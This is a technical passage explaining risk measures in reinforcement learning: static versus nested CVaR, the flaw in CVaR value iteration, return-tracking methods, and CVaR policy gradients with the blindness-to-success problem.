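*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) brought these ideas into economics. It shows that, under suitable conditions, penalizing divergence and capping it lead to the same decisions, with the penalty weight 1/β acting as the Lagrange multiplier on the cap. It also shows that a risk-averse decision maker who trusts the model can behave exactly like a risk-neutral one who distrusts it.

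Hansen and colleagues want the adversary's models to be hard to tell apart from the original with limited data. By that standard, EVaR at α = 1/3 can be very cautious. It allows the adversary to use a model in which the safer short cut fails one time in ten. If that were the true rate, fifty trips in a row without a failure would have a probability of only about 0.5%, so an owner with such a record could dismiss that rate.

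| Measure | Adversary's constraint | Tuning parameter | Least cautious limit | Most cautious limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVaR | Makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely | α | Mean at α = 1 | Worst case as α → 0 |
| Entropic objective | Pays (1/β) × KL divergence | β | Mean as β → 0 | Worst case as β → ∞; with unbounded costs, possible breakdown at a finite β |
| EVaR | Keeps KL divergence within log(1/α) | α | Mean at α = 1 | Worst case as α → 0 |
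| TVaR | Moves at most √(½ log(1/α)) of the probability | α | Mean at α = 1 | Worst case as α → 0 |

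## Should risk be measured over the whole episode or at every step?

A static risk measure applies once, to the return of the whole episode. A nested risk measure, also called iterated or dynamic, applies again at every step to the value of what follows. For an episode with three rewards and no discounting, the two versions of CVaR are

static: CVaR_α[r₀ + r₁ + r₂]

nested: r₀ + CVaR_α[ r₁ + CVaR_α[r₂ | s₁] ]

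The state after the first step is s₁. The inner CVaR has a separate value for each possible s₁, and the outer CVaR treats those values as outcomes. Like static CVaR, the nested version equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α goes to 0, but the two versions can differ widely for values of α in between.

### Plans that look wrong midway

The main argument for nested measures is that a plan chosen by static CVaR can look wrong once it is under way. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example at α = 0.1. The agent's first move returns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. At B the agent can take a guaranteed return of 0 or a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

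Measured from the start of the episode, the worst tenth of episodes are exactly those that reach B. Their average return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 if the agent plans to gamble there and 0 if it plans to take the certain return, so static CVaR favours the gamble. But if the agent applies CVaR at 0.1 again when it reaches B, it considers only the worst tenth of what can still happen, where the gamble returns −2. It therefore abandons its plan and takes the certain 0.

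The adversary uses up its whole budget of 10 by making B certain, so the risk level that fits the original plan at B is 1. An agent that adjusts α this way at each step will keep to the plan.

Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, call a risk measure time-consistent if a prospect that scores at least as well as another in every possible next state also scores at least as well now. Static CVaR violates this rule in the two-branch example from Artzner and colleagues. At α = 2/3, each branch has a CVaR of 1, so on either branch the agent would refuse to swap its prospects for a certain return of 0. At the start, however, the CVaR is −1, so the agent would accept the same swap.

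Nested measures are time-consistent because the current score depends on the future only through the scores at the next step, and never falls when those scores rise. According to *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015), Ruszczyński proved the converse in 2010: a time-consistent measure can be written as a chain of one-step measures.

Among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, only the mean and the worst case are both static and nested, as Shapiro and Li (2026) recall in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. The entropic objective also has this property, but it is not coherent. Applying it in stages gives the same result as applying it once, although with discounting β has to shrink by a factor of γ at each step.

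Iancu and colleagues report that critics regard time inconsistency as a sign of irrational behaviour. The objection seems weaker for software, because designers can fix the whole policy in advance and prevent the agent from revising it. In the example above, revising the policy would also reduce its value by the owner's original measure from 0.7 to 0.

An agent committed to a static CVaR plan can look reckless to someone who sees only the later part of an episode. Gagne and Dayan show this with an agent that starts in the top left corner of a grid. Leaving by the right edge returns 3, leaving by the left edge returns −2, and falling off the bottom returns −15. Any move may slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At α = 0.18, an agent committed to the static plan heads right from every square, even on the bottom row, whereas an agent that started on that row with the same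 α would head left and quit. An agent that applies CVaR afresh to the remaining return at every step sets out to the right but turns back after slipping, and the nested agent quits immediately.

### An adversary with a fresh budget

Nested CVaR allows ordinary dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the episode. The Bellman equation, the recursion that defines the best achievable value of each state, becomes

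V(s) = max over a of CVaR_α[ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

where s′ is the random next state. The only change from the usual equation is that CVaR replaces the expectation. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, prove that some optimal policy needs only the current state, for a general class of nested measures. When the horizon is infinite, it can use the same rule at every step.

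Shapiro and Li caution that a policy can be optimal at the start under a nested measure and still choose poor actions later. CVaR ignores improvements above its threshold, so poor decisions on a lucky branch may leave the starting score unchanged. A policy computed backwards avoids this if it takes the best action in every state, including states that don't affect the starting score.

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, showed which adversary corresponds to the nested objective. Replacing the CVaR in the Bellman equation with its dual representation gives

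V(s) = max over a of min over ξ of E[ ξ(s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ) ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

This is the Bellman equation of a robust MDP, in which the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie within some set and plans for the worst ones. The set contains every model in which no transition is more than 1/α times as likely as in the original. Osogami proves that the two problems have the same optimal actions and extends the result to weighted averages of CVaRs at different risk levels. If rewards are also random, the adversary may reweight them separately.

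The adversary gets a fresh budget of 1/α at every step, whatever it did before. Researchers call such an uncertainty set rectangular because it is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. The set for static CVaR is not rectangular, because the limit on the product of the multipliers makes the adversary's choices at different steps depend on each other. Rectangularity lets the backward calculation find the adversary's best choice in one state without considering its choices elsewhere. Chow and colleagues note that without rectangularity, solving robust MDPs is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently.

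Osogami's result also shows when nested CVaR is appropriate. If a wet floor could triple the probability of a slip at every step of the episode, nested CVaR at α = 1/3 gives a guarantee on the expected return, but static CVaR at the same α does not.

### How caution compounds

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and, at each step, independently loses 1 with probability 0.1. The return is minus the number of losses, so its mean is −10 and its worst case is −100.

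To estimate the static CVaR at α = 1/3, we can approximate the number of losses by a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The average over the worst third of a normal distribution lies about 1.09 standard deviations from the mean, so the static CVaR is about −10 − 1.09 × 3 = −13.3.

For the nested CVaR, the adversary triples the probability of a loss at every step, from 0.1 to 0.3. The average loss per step is then 0.3, and the expected total return is −30.

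| Steps | Mean | Static CVaR, α = 1/3 | Nested CVaR, α = 1/3 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1 |
| 100 | −10 | −13.3 | −30 | −100 |
| 10,000 | −1,000 | −1,033 | −3,000 | −10,000 |

With one step, the two measures are identical. With more steps, the gap between the static CVaR and the mean grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, because independent losses partly average out over the episode. The nested CVaR's gap from the mean grows in proportion to the number of steps, because it adds a separate allowance for bad luck at each step.

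Under the original probabilities, an episode with 30 or more losses happens about once in 40 million. The static CVaR would reach −30 only at an α of about 0.00000003. The designer would have to raise the nested CVaR's α from 1/3 to about 0.75 to bring it up to −13.3, and for 10,000 steps the matching α is about 0.97. An α that suits one horizon, or one version of the measure, can't just be reused for another.

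Compounding can also let a very unlikely outcome determine the agent's choice. Gagne and Dayan extend their first example with a chain of further chance events, each with probability 0.1, that ends in a return of −5. If the agent makes the first move, this outcome has a probability of 0.0001, so the static CVaR at α = 0.1 hardly changes. But the nested adversary can multiply each of the four probabilities in the chain by 10, which makes the −5 certain. Under the nested objective, the agent will therefore accept a certain return of −4 at the start if that option is available.

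### When the nested measure is less cautious

Nested risk can be less conservative than static risk, although Chow and colleagues call it very conservative and the examples above fit that description. Suppose a task has two steps, each of which fails with probability 0.1, and the return is 100 if both succeed and 0 otherwise. The overall probability of failure is 0.19. At α = 1/3 the static adversary triples this to 0.57, so the static CVaR is 43. The nested adversary triples the failure probability at each step to 0.3, so both steps succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The nested CVaR is therefore 49, which is higher and so less conservative than the static CVaR.

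The difference comes from the running budget. Both adversaries can raise the probability of failure at the first step from 0.1 to 0.3, which lowers the probability of success from 0.9 to 0.7, a multiplier of 7/9. After a success, the static adversary has a remaining budget of 3 ÷ (7/9), or about 3.86, so it can make the second step fail with probability 0.386. The nested adversary has a budget of 3 at the second step because its budget resets and it cannot carry anything over from a successful first step. It also gets a new budget after a failure, but this has no effect here because a failure at the first step has already ruined the task.

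The same thing happens with the robot that could crash at any of 100 steps. With a budget of 5, the nested adversary raises the overall crash probability to about 39%, compared with 48% for the static adversary, because some of the extra crashes would come after the robot had already crashed. Static CVaR is at least as cautious as nested CVaR whenever a single failure determines the whole return, but nested CVaR becomes much more cautious when many independent losses add up.

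Iancu and colleagues prove that repeating CVaR at each stage can overstate or understate the static risk. With two stages, using the mean at one and CVaR at the other is always less cautious than static CVaR. A measure is guaranteed to be more cautious only if it applies the worst case at the last stage. In the two-branch example, whose static CVaR is −1, applying the worst case within each branch and CVaR at the start gives −17.5, while swapping the two gives 1.

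Their paper also reports a complaint from managers that assessments compounded over time feel overly conservative. Nested scores are also hard to interpret. An owner can easily say how much the worst third of deliveries matters, but taking the worst third at each of 100 steps doesn't correspond to any particular fraction of deliveries. Static CVaR therefore seems the better choice when the owner cares about whole episodes and trusts the model's probabilities reasonably well. The nested version makes more sense if the same modelling error could recur at every step.

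### Learning the nested and per-stage versions

Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state from sampled transitions. Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, work with a version for nested CVaR that Huang and Haskell developed. For each state and action, an inner loop learns the target w from the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. An outer loop then moves the action's value towards

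w − (w − x)₊/α,

where x is the sampled reward plus the discounted value of the next state. At α = 0.2 this equals 5x − 4w whenever x is below w. If the inner loop has set w too high by 1, each such sample pulls the action's value towards a number that is 4 too low.

Wu and colleagues reduce these errors by adjusting step sizes and sampling during training, without changing the objective. This cut the average error in the Bellman equation by about 85% over 20 random seeds. In a test on daily Bitcoin trading, the learned policy earned 23.6% with 9.6% volatility, while buying and holding earned 35.4% with 47.9% volatility. The algorithm optimises risk compounded from day to day, so this test does not show that it finds the best policy for the tail of the total return.

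*Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) covers a broader class of nested objectives, whose values need not scale in proportion to the reward. Learning is harder when the risk level α is low or the horizon is long. For nested CVaR, the best bound on the number of samples cited in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) is proportional to 1/(α²(1 − γ)⁴), where γ is the discount factor. Halving α quadruples this bound, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

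Long-run CVaR applies to systems that run indefinitely. It is the average of the worst fraction α of single-period rewards once the system has settled into a steady state. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, learn it from one continuous run. For a fixed w, the target formula turns each period's reward into an adjusted reward, and the agent can maximise its ordinary average. But the right w depends on the policy, so it changes as the policy improves. Their algorithm therefore updates w, the action values and the policy together, with the policy changing most slowly. They prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy, and only if training comes close enough to one at a late enough stage. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, the method came closer to the best CVaR on average than an earlier algorithm by Rojas and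 Lee.

As Wang and colleagues point out, long-run CVaR is the same whether bad periods are isolated or clustered. Suppose a machine loses 1 in a tenth of all periods. The losses may be independent, or they may fill one in ten blocks of 100 periods. At α = 1/3, the long-run CVaR is −0.3 per period in both cases. The nested CVaR of a block is −30 in both cases if the first period reveals whether the block is a losing one. Only the static CVaR of a block differs, at −13.3 with independent losses and −30 with clustered ones.

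## Does the equivalence survive when the policy is being optimised?

The match between static CVaR and a budgeted adversary holds for any fixed policy. The policy with the best CVaR is therefore also the one that does best on average against the adversary:

max over π of CVaR_α(Z) = max over π of min over ξ of E[ξZ],

where π is the policy and ξ the adversary's weights. The order on the right-hand side matters. The agent commits to a policy first, and the adversary then picks the weights that hurt that policy most. A popular algorithm for finding the best policy reverses part of this order, and it can return the wrong policy as a result.

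### Adding the risk level to the state

Nested CVaR has a Bellman equation on the ordinary states, but static CVaR does not. Chow and colleagues tried to supply one by making the current risk level y part of the state. They started from a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler, which splits the CVaR of a fixed policy into CVaRs from the possible next states s′:

CVaR_y(from s) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{yξ(s′)}(from s′).

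Here CVaR_y(from s) is the CVaR of the return still to come. As before, the weights ξ average 1 and cannot exceed 1/y, and multiplying the probability of s′ by ξ changes the risk level at s′ to yξ.

To choose a policy as well as evaluate one, Chow and colleagues put a maximum over actions in front:

V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over ξ of Σ P(s′|s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }.

CVaR value iteration starts with a guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the gap between any two guesses by at most γ, so every starting guess converges to the same V. To act, the agent starts at y = α and looks up the best action. After each transition it multiplies y by the weight that the solution gives to the state it has reached.

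Because y can take any value between 0 and 1, the algorithm stores V at a few levels of y and interpolates between them. It interpolates y × V instead of V, since y × CVaR_y is made up of straight segments when the return has finitely many values. Solving the grid of obstacles described earlier took about two hours with 21 levels. The method was appealing because one run seemed to give the optimal policy for every starting risk level. Chow and colleagues also offered a proof that the result approaches the true optimum as the levels get closer together.

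### The agent moves out of turn

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) exposed a mistake in the proof with a small example in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. An episode starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and lasts one step. In s₂ the return is always 10. In s₁ the agent can play safe for a return of 0, or gamble, which returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The risk level α is 0.5.

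There are two policies to compare. If the agent plays safe in s₁, the worst half of episodes are those that start there, and the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, a fifth of all episodes return −50, and the rest of the worst half return 10. The CVaR is then

(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14.

Tossing a coin between the actions doesn't help, because a mixture of two policies never has a higher CVaR than the better of the two. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the dynamic program returns 4.

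The adversary has a budget of 2, so it can set the probability q of starting in s₁ to anything from 0 to 1. The multiplier on s₁ is 2q, which changes the risk level there from 0.5 to q. The overall value for each choice of q is:

| Probability q of s₁ (also the risk level there) | Value if the agent plays safe | Value if the agent gambles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
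| 1 | 0 | 40 |

Against a fixed policy, the adversary picks the lowest number in that policy's column. This gives the true CVaRs, which are 0 for the safe policy (at q = 1) and −14 for the gamble (at q = 0.4).

In the dynamic program, the adversary must choose the row first, and the agent then picks the better column. If the adversary sends every episode to s₁, it has no budget left to make the gamble fail more often, so the agent gambles and earns 40 on average. If the adversary keeps some budget by choosing q = 0.4, the agent plays safe and gets 6. The adversary's best choice is q = 0.6, where both actions give 4.

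The adversary is only a device for calculating CVaR, and no one actually changes the odds of starting in s₁, so the agent has nothing to respond to. When the agent runs its policy, it works out its risk level from the program's solution, so it always arrives in s₁ at level 0.6 and takes the same action there. The value of 4 would require the agent to switch actions if the adversary chose differently.

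The error comes from the term V(s′, yξ(s′)) in the Bellman equation, which contains the agent's next choice and makes it depend on the weight the adversary has just chosen. It is easy to miss because the equation correctly puts the maximum over actions before the minimum over weights. Using finer risk levels doesn't help, since the example involves no interpolation. Hau and colleagues suspect that the mistake went unnoticed because the method is correct for evaluating a fixed policy.

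Moving second can only help the agent, so the program's value is never below the true optimum. Overestimating is the wrong kind of error for a safety method, but it does provide a useful check. The true CVaR of the returned policy, which we can estimate by simulation, cannot exceed the optimum, and the optimum cannot exceed the program's value. The policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at most the difference between its true CVaR and the program's value, and it is optimal if the two are equal.

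The crash counts from Chow and colleagues' obstacle experiment are still valid, but they can't show that no other policy had a better CVaR at α = 0.11.

### When the wrong policy comes out

At q = 0.6 the two actions tie, so the program could still return the safe policy in this example if it happened to break the tie that way. Hau and colleagues therefore give a second example, in which the program never selects the best action. It has three actions in s₁, which I will call safe, moderate and bold.

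Episodes again start in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and α is 0.5. The safe action always returns 0, and s₂ always returns 200. The program's value is 100, but the policy it returns has a CVaR of 0. The moderate action has a CVaR of 50, and it is the only optimal action for any α between 0.375 and 0.6875. Hau and colleagues can make the loss arbitrarily large by changing the bold action's reward.

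Godbout and Durand used this example to find out what goes wrong. They call the difference between the program's value for a policy and the policy's true CVaR the evaluation gap, which is 100 here. They then ask whether the adversary's true worst case can be written as a sequence of running risk levels. The levels have to meet three conditions, which the paper calls risk-assignment consistency constraints:

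- at the end of each trajectory, the level equals α times the adversary's weight on that trajectory;
- at every step, the levels of the possible next states average to the current level;
- at the level assigned to each state, the policy chooses the action that the trajectory actually contains.

The gap is zero exactly when some worst-case weighting meets all three conditions. The running budget described earlier always meets the first two, so a gap appears only when no weighting that meets those two also meets the third.

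In the example, the program's policy is to play safe in s₁ at levels up to 0.5 and take the bold action above that. The program's solution leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, so the agent reaches s₁ at level 0.5 and plays safe, and the value is the average of 0 and 200, which is 100. But the worst half of this agent's episodes are those that start in s₁, and the adversary can single them out only by doubling their probability. That raises the level in s₁ to 1, where the agent takes the bold action. The calculation therefore omits the case that determines the CVaR, in which the adversary doubles the probability of s₁ and the agent still plays safe. Ordinary policies ignore the risk level and so avoid this conflict, which is why the method evaluates them correctly.

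Godbout and Durand also prove that a single policy that uses only the state and the current risk level may not be optimal for every starting level, whatever algorithm computes it. In the same example, the best action in s₁ is safe for a starting level of 0.25, moderate for 0.5 and bold for 0.75. The adversary's multipliers on s₁ are 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively, so the agent arrives at level 0.5 in all three cases, and such a policy cannot choose a different action for each.

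Godbout and Durand do not know how common evaluation gaps are, or how to detect one without calculating the policy's CVaR separately. They still see practical value in the approach because a risk level lies between 0 and 1 for every task.

### Which published methods inherit the error

Hau and colleagues trace the faulty step, or claims that depend on it, through several later works:

- Stanko and Macek's faster version of CVaR value iteration (2019);
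- Chapman and colleagues' safety analysis of stochastic systems (2019), although that group also hinted at the problem;
- Jin and colleagues' motion planner for automated vehicles (2019);
- *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which extended the method without proof to agents unsure of their environment;
- Ding and Feinberg's work on computing optimal CVaR policies (2022 and 2023).

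Pflug and Pichler's original decomposition is sound, since it concerns only fixed policies, and so is the equivalence between CVaR and the budgeted adversary.

Ni and Lai proposed a similar method for EVaR in 2022, but it fails even at evaluating a fixed policy. Suppose the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α is 0.75. Their formula gives 1/3, which is the CVaR, while the true EVaR is about 0.14. Hau and colleagues found a correct formula for evaluating EVaR, but it also fails when the agent optimises its policy.

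For VaR, the equivalence survives optimisation. The VaR is the highest threshold that the return falls below with probability at most α. Decomposing it over next states means dividing this allowed probability among them, and the best division is the one that makes the threshold as high as possible. The division and the policy are therefore both chosen to maximise the threshold, and two maximisations can be done in either order. Li and colleagues had already published a method of this kind in 2022, which needed only technical corrections.

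### Tracking the return instead

A correct method for static CVaR existed before any of this. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, started from the target formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev instead of the adversary. Restated for returns, their problem is

max over π of CVaR_α(Z) = max over w of [ w − (1/α) min over π of E(w − Z)₊ ].

The agent benefits from a good choice of target w just as it benefits from a good policy, so choosing w first does no harm. For a fixed w, the agent has to minimise its expected shortfall. This is an ordinary problem once the state includes how much of the target remains. After a reward r, the remaining target becomes

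w′ = (w − r)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the remainder in the units of the next step. Bäuerle and Ott prove that the current state and the remaining target are all the agent needs to know about the past.

In the two-action example, the agent minimises its expected shortfall in s₁ by playing safe when the remaining target is below 33⅓ and gambling when it is above. At α = 0.5, any starting target from 0 to 10 is optimal, so the agent plays safe and the formula gives the correct CVaR of 0.

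The remaining target also removes, in a sense, the time inconsistency of static CVaR. Bäuerle and Ott point out that an agent that keeps its target and updates it as rewards arrive will find the rest of the plan optimal at every step. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), this is because a static objective concerns the distribution of returns as seen from the start, and the agent can use the running total to work out how its present choice will affect that distribution. Researchers have since extended the idea to expected utility and to weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels.

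This approach can handle every starting risk level at once, although Godbout and Durand describe it as limited to one at a time. The risk level α affects only the agent's choice of starting target and does not appear in the shortfall problem, so a single table giving an action for each state and remaining target works for every α. In the two-action example, the best starting target is 10 at α = 0.7, which leads the agent to play safe, and 100 at α = 0.8, which leads it to gamble. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because it covers policies that depend on the running risk level, and these depend on the remaining target instead.

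The search for the target can stop at a local maximum. At α = 0.8, the bracket reaches 3.75 at w = 10, drops below zero, and then rises to 6.25 at w = 100. A search that started low and stopped at the first peak would return the safe policy, which is wrong at that level.

Recent theoretical work uses this kind of state. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracks the accumulated cost in its study of static risk measures, and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) subtracts each reward from a running threshold.

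### Spreading the reward over the episode

The return-tracking method is correct but awkward to use. The remaining target is a continuous quantity whose range depends on the task's rewards, so a table needs many more entries. Learning is also difficult because the shortfall is known only at the end of the episode. Every earlier step has a reward of zero, and in a task without an end the agent never receives feedback.

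Muni and colleagues show that this can make the usual algorithms fail completely. With no reward to add, each round of value iteration averages the old values and multiplies them by γ. Any bounded initial guess therefore shrinks to zero everywhere, and all actions look equally good. The true values are unbounded because the shortfall grows with the target. Bäuerle and Ott's guarantee covers only initial guesses of a special unbounded form.

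Muni and colleagues' remedy is to pay the agent at every step for the progress it makes towards the target:

r̃ = w₊ − (w − r)₊,

where w₊ is w if positive and zero otherwise. Because (w − r)₊ equals γ times the next step's w′₊, all the intermediate terms cancel when we add up the discounted payments. The total is w₊ − (w − Z)₊ for the starting target w. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the payments is the same as minimising the expected shortfall.

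In the paper's example, γ is 0.5, the starting target is 0, and the rewards are 1, −3, 1 and then 0 forever. The first adjusted reward is 0 because the agent has already met its target, but the step leaves a surplus worth 2 in the next step's units. This surplus offsets part of the loss of 3, so the second adjusted reward is −1, and the third is 1. The discounted adjusted rewards add up to −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. This equals the return, so the agent falls 0.25 short of its target.

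With these payments the values are bounded, and value iteration converges to the right answer from any bounded guess. The agent can also ignore targets outside the range of possible returns. On a grid of targets with spacing Δ, rounding always down or always up gives a lower or an upper bound on the best CVaR, each within

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

of the true value. The guarantee weakens for cautious agents and long horizons. With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.05, a spacing of 0.01 guarantees an error of no more than 3.8.

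The same change makes Q-learning possible. Each observed reward determines the next remaining target for every current target, so a single transition can update the whole grid of targets. Muni and colleagues prove that the method converges under standard conditions, one of which is that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

They tested both algorithms on a small map where each step carries a penalty of 1 and entering a crater carries a penalty of 10. They used a grid of about 5,000 targets, and one run of each algorithm supplied the policies for all values of α from 0.01 to 1. As α fell, the agent entered fewer craters and the worst returns improved. Q-learning closely matched value iteration except at α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the agent switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. These tests used tables, and the method has yet to be tried with neural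 networks, which could handle the remaining target without a grid.

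## How is a policy trained directly on its worst episodes?

Policy gradient methods need neither tables nor a grid of targets. They describe the policy by a list of adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, which determine the probability π_θ(a|s) of each action a in each state s. A training program runs a batch of episodes, estimates how a small change in θ would affect the objective, and moves θ in the direction that improves it. For the mean return, that direction is the gradient

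∇E[Z] = E[ Z × Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ],

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode. Moving θ along ∇log π_θ(a|s) makes action a more likely in state s, so the update favours actions from episodes with high returns.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the corresponding formula for CVaR. If v is the VaR at level α, then

∇CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) E[ 1{Z ≤ v} × (Z − v) × Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ].

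The factor 1{Z ≤ v} is 1 for episodes at or below the VaR and 0 for all others.

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose the return varies continuously, with density f. The CVaR is 1/α times the integral of z f(z) over all returns up to v. A change in θ affects this integral in two ways, by changing the density below the threshold and by moving the threshold:

∇CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) [ ∫ z ∇f(z) dz + v f(v) ∇v ].

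The probability below the threshold is α whatever the policy, so its gradient must be zero:

∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(v) ∇v = 0.

Using the second equation to replace f(v)∇v in the first gives

∇CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫ (z − v) ∇f(z) dz.

Since ∇f = f × ∇log f, this integral is an expectation, which a program can estimate from sampled episodes. The same argument works for whole trajectories. A trajectory's probability is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the program can compute the estimate without the transition probabilities.

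In the ordinary policy gradient, we can subtract any constant from the returns without changing the expected update, but in the CVaR gradient we must subtract the VaR. Tamar and colleagues illustrate this with normally distributed returns with mean θ and standard deviation 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ raises the CVaR by the same amount, so the true gradient is 1. Without the subtraction, the formula gives about 1 − 0.8θ, which has the wrong sign once θ exceeds 1.25. (The paper has the sign of θ reversed.) When most returns are positive, the uncorrected update makes even the worst episodes more likely.

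With the correct constant, Z − v is never positive in the tail. The update therefore only makes actions from bad episodes less likely, and other actions become more likely because the probabilities must sum to 1.

This method avoids the error in CVaR value iteration because each update concerns the CVaR of one fixed policy. However, it finds only a local optimum. Most versions also use policies that depend only on the current state, although the best CVaR policy may also have to depend on the remaining target.

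### One update, step by step

For their test on the game Tetris, Tamar and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per update and α = 0.05. An update of that size works as follows, with invented returns:

1. The program runs 1,000 episodes with the current policy.
2. It sorts the returns and takes the 50th lowest, say 20, as its estimate of the VaR.
3. It gives the 950 episodes above the threshold a weight of 0.
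4. It gives each of the other 50 a weight of (Z − 20)/50. A return of −30 has a weight of −1, a return of 10 has a weight of −0.2, and the 50th episode itself has a weight of 0.
5. It multiplies each weight by that episode's summed gradients of log-probabilities, adds up the results, and moves θ a small step in that direction.

An episode that returns 500 therefore has no more influence than one that returns 21. EPOpt applies the same selection to episodes from many simulated models.

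The VaR and gradient estimates are slightly biased, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of episodes. Tamar and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum if the batches slowly grow.

In this version of Tetris, clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points. Waiting to clear several lines together earns more points but lets the pile rise. The agent trained on CVaR had a lower average score than one trained with the ordinary policy gradient, but a higher CVaR. The largest difference between the policies was that the CVaR agent avoided deep wells, which are narrow gaps that can earn many points once filled.

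### Too few episodes in the tail

The gradient estimate effectively averages over only the worst αN of the N episodes. With α = 0.05 and N = 1,000, that is 50 episodes. If returns vary equally in both cases, an average over 50 episodes is about 4.5 times as noisy as one over 1,000. Getting 1,000 tail episodes at the same α would require running 20,000.

Tamar and colleagues also tried α = 0.01 with 200 episodes. The estimated VaR is then the second-lowest return, so without ties only the lowest-return episode contributes to the update. Importance sampling made learning more than twice as fast. They ran the episodes in a simulator altered to make transitions to states of low estimated value more likely, then weighted each episode by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. The alteration has the same exponential form as the entropic adversary's. This method requires a simulator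 whose transition probabilities researchers can change.

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) prove that sampling exactly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 1/α, which is 20 when α = 0.05.

### Blindness to success

More episodes do not solve the second problem, which Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. They demonstrate it in the Guarded Maze, where the agent receives a reward of 16 for reaching a target and loses 1 for every step, up to a total step penalty of 32. The shortest route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and imposes a random penalty that averages 32. A longer route avoids the zone.

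If the short route takes 8 steps and the long one 20, the short route has a mean return of 1.6 and a CVaR of about −68 at α = 0.05. The long route always returns −4, so a cautious agent should choose it. But an untrained agent mostly wanders until it has lost 32 points. An early batch of ten episodes might contain six such failures, two trips by the long route, and two by the short route with no guard present. The table shows each episode's weight in the update, (Z − v)/(αN), at three risk levels.

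| Outcome | Episodes | Return | Weight at α = 0.2 | Weight at α = 0.8 | Weight at α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never reaches the target | 6 | −32 | 0 | −3.5 | −4 |
| Long route | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Short route, no guard | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.2, the threshold is the second-lowest return, −32. The failures get zero weight because they lie exactly at the threshold, and the successes get zero weight because they lie above it. The gradient is therefore zero, so the policy doesn't change and the next batch will probably look much like this one.

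Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a tail barrier when a fraction β of its worst episodes all have the same return. If β is larger than α, learning can resume only when, by luck, fewer than a fraction α of a batch's episodes fall in this flat tail. The probability that this happens at any of n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With 400 episodes per update, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the probability is below one in ten million even over a million updates. Larger batches reduce it further because chance has less effect on them.

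Tamar and colleagues assume continuous returns in their derivation, which excludes this case. For tasks with discrete returns, they suggest adding a little random noise to the total. In the maze, this would make the gradient nonzero but only proportional to the noise, so learning would still be extremely slow.

In Greenberg and colleagues' experiment, the agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch of 400. None of those episodes was ever among the batch's worst 20, so the agent never learned to prefer that route. Starting from a policy trained to maximize mean return did not help, because it led the agent to the short route.

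### Relaxing α and sampling harder cases

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first is to start training at α = 1 and lower α steadily to the intended level over the first 80% of updates. In the table, failures have negative weights at α = 1 and α = 0.8, so the agent learns to reach the target. Once failures are rarer than the intended α, they are no longer a barrier.

On its own, this change led the agent to the short route, which is best on average. The second part therefore makes the training conditions harder, using a technique for sampling rare events called the cross-entropy method. In the maze it works like this:

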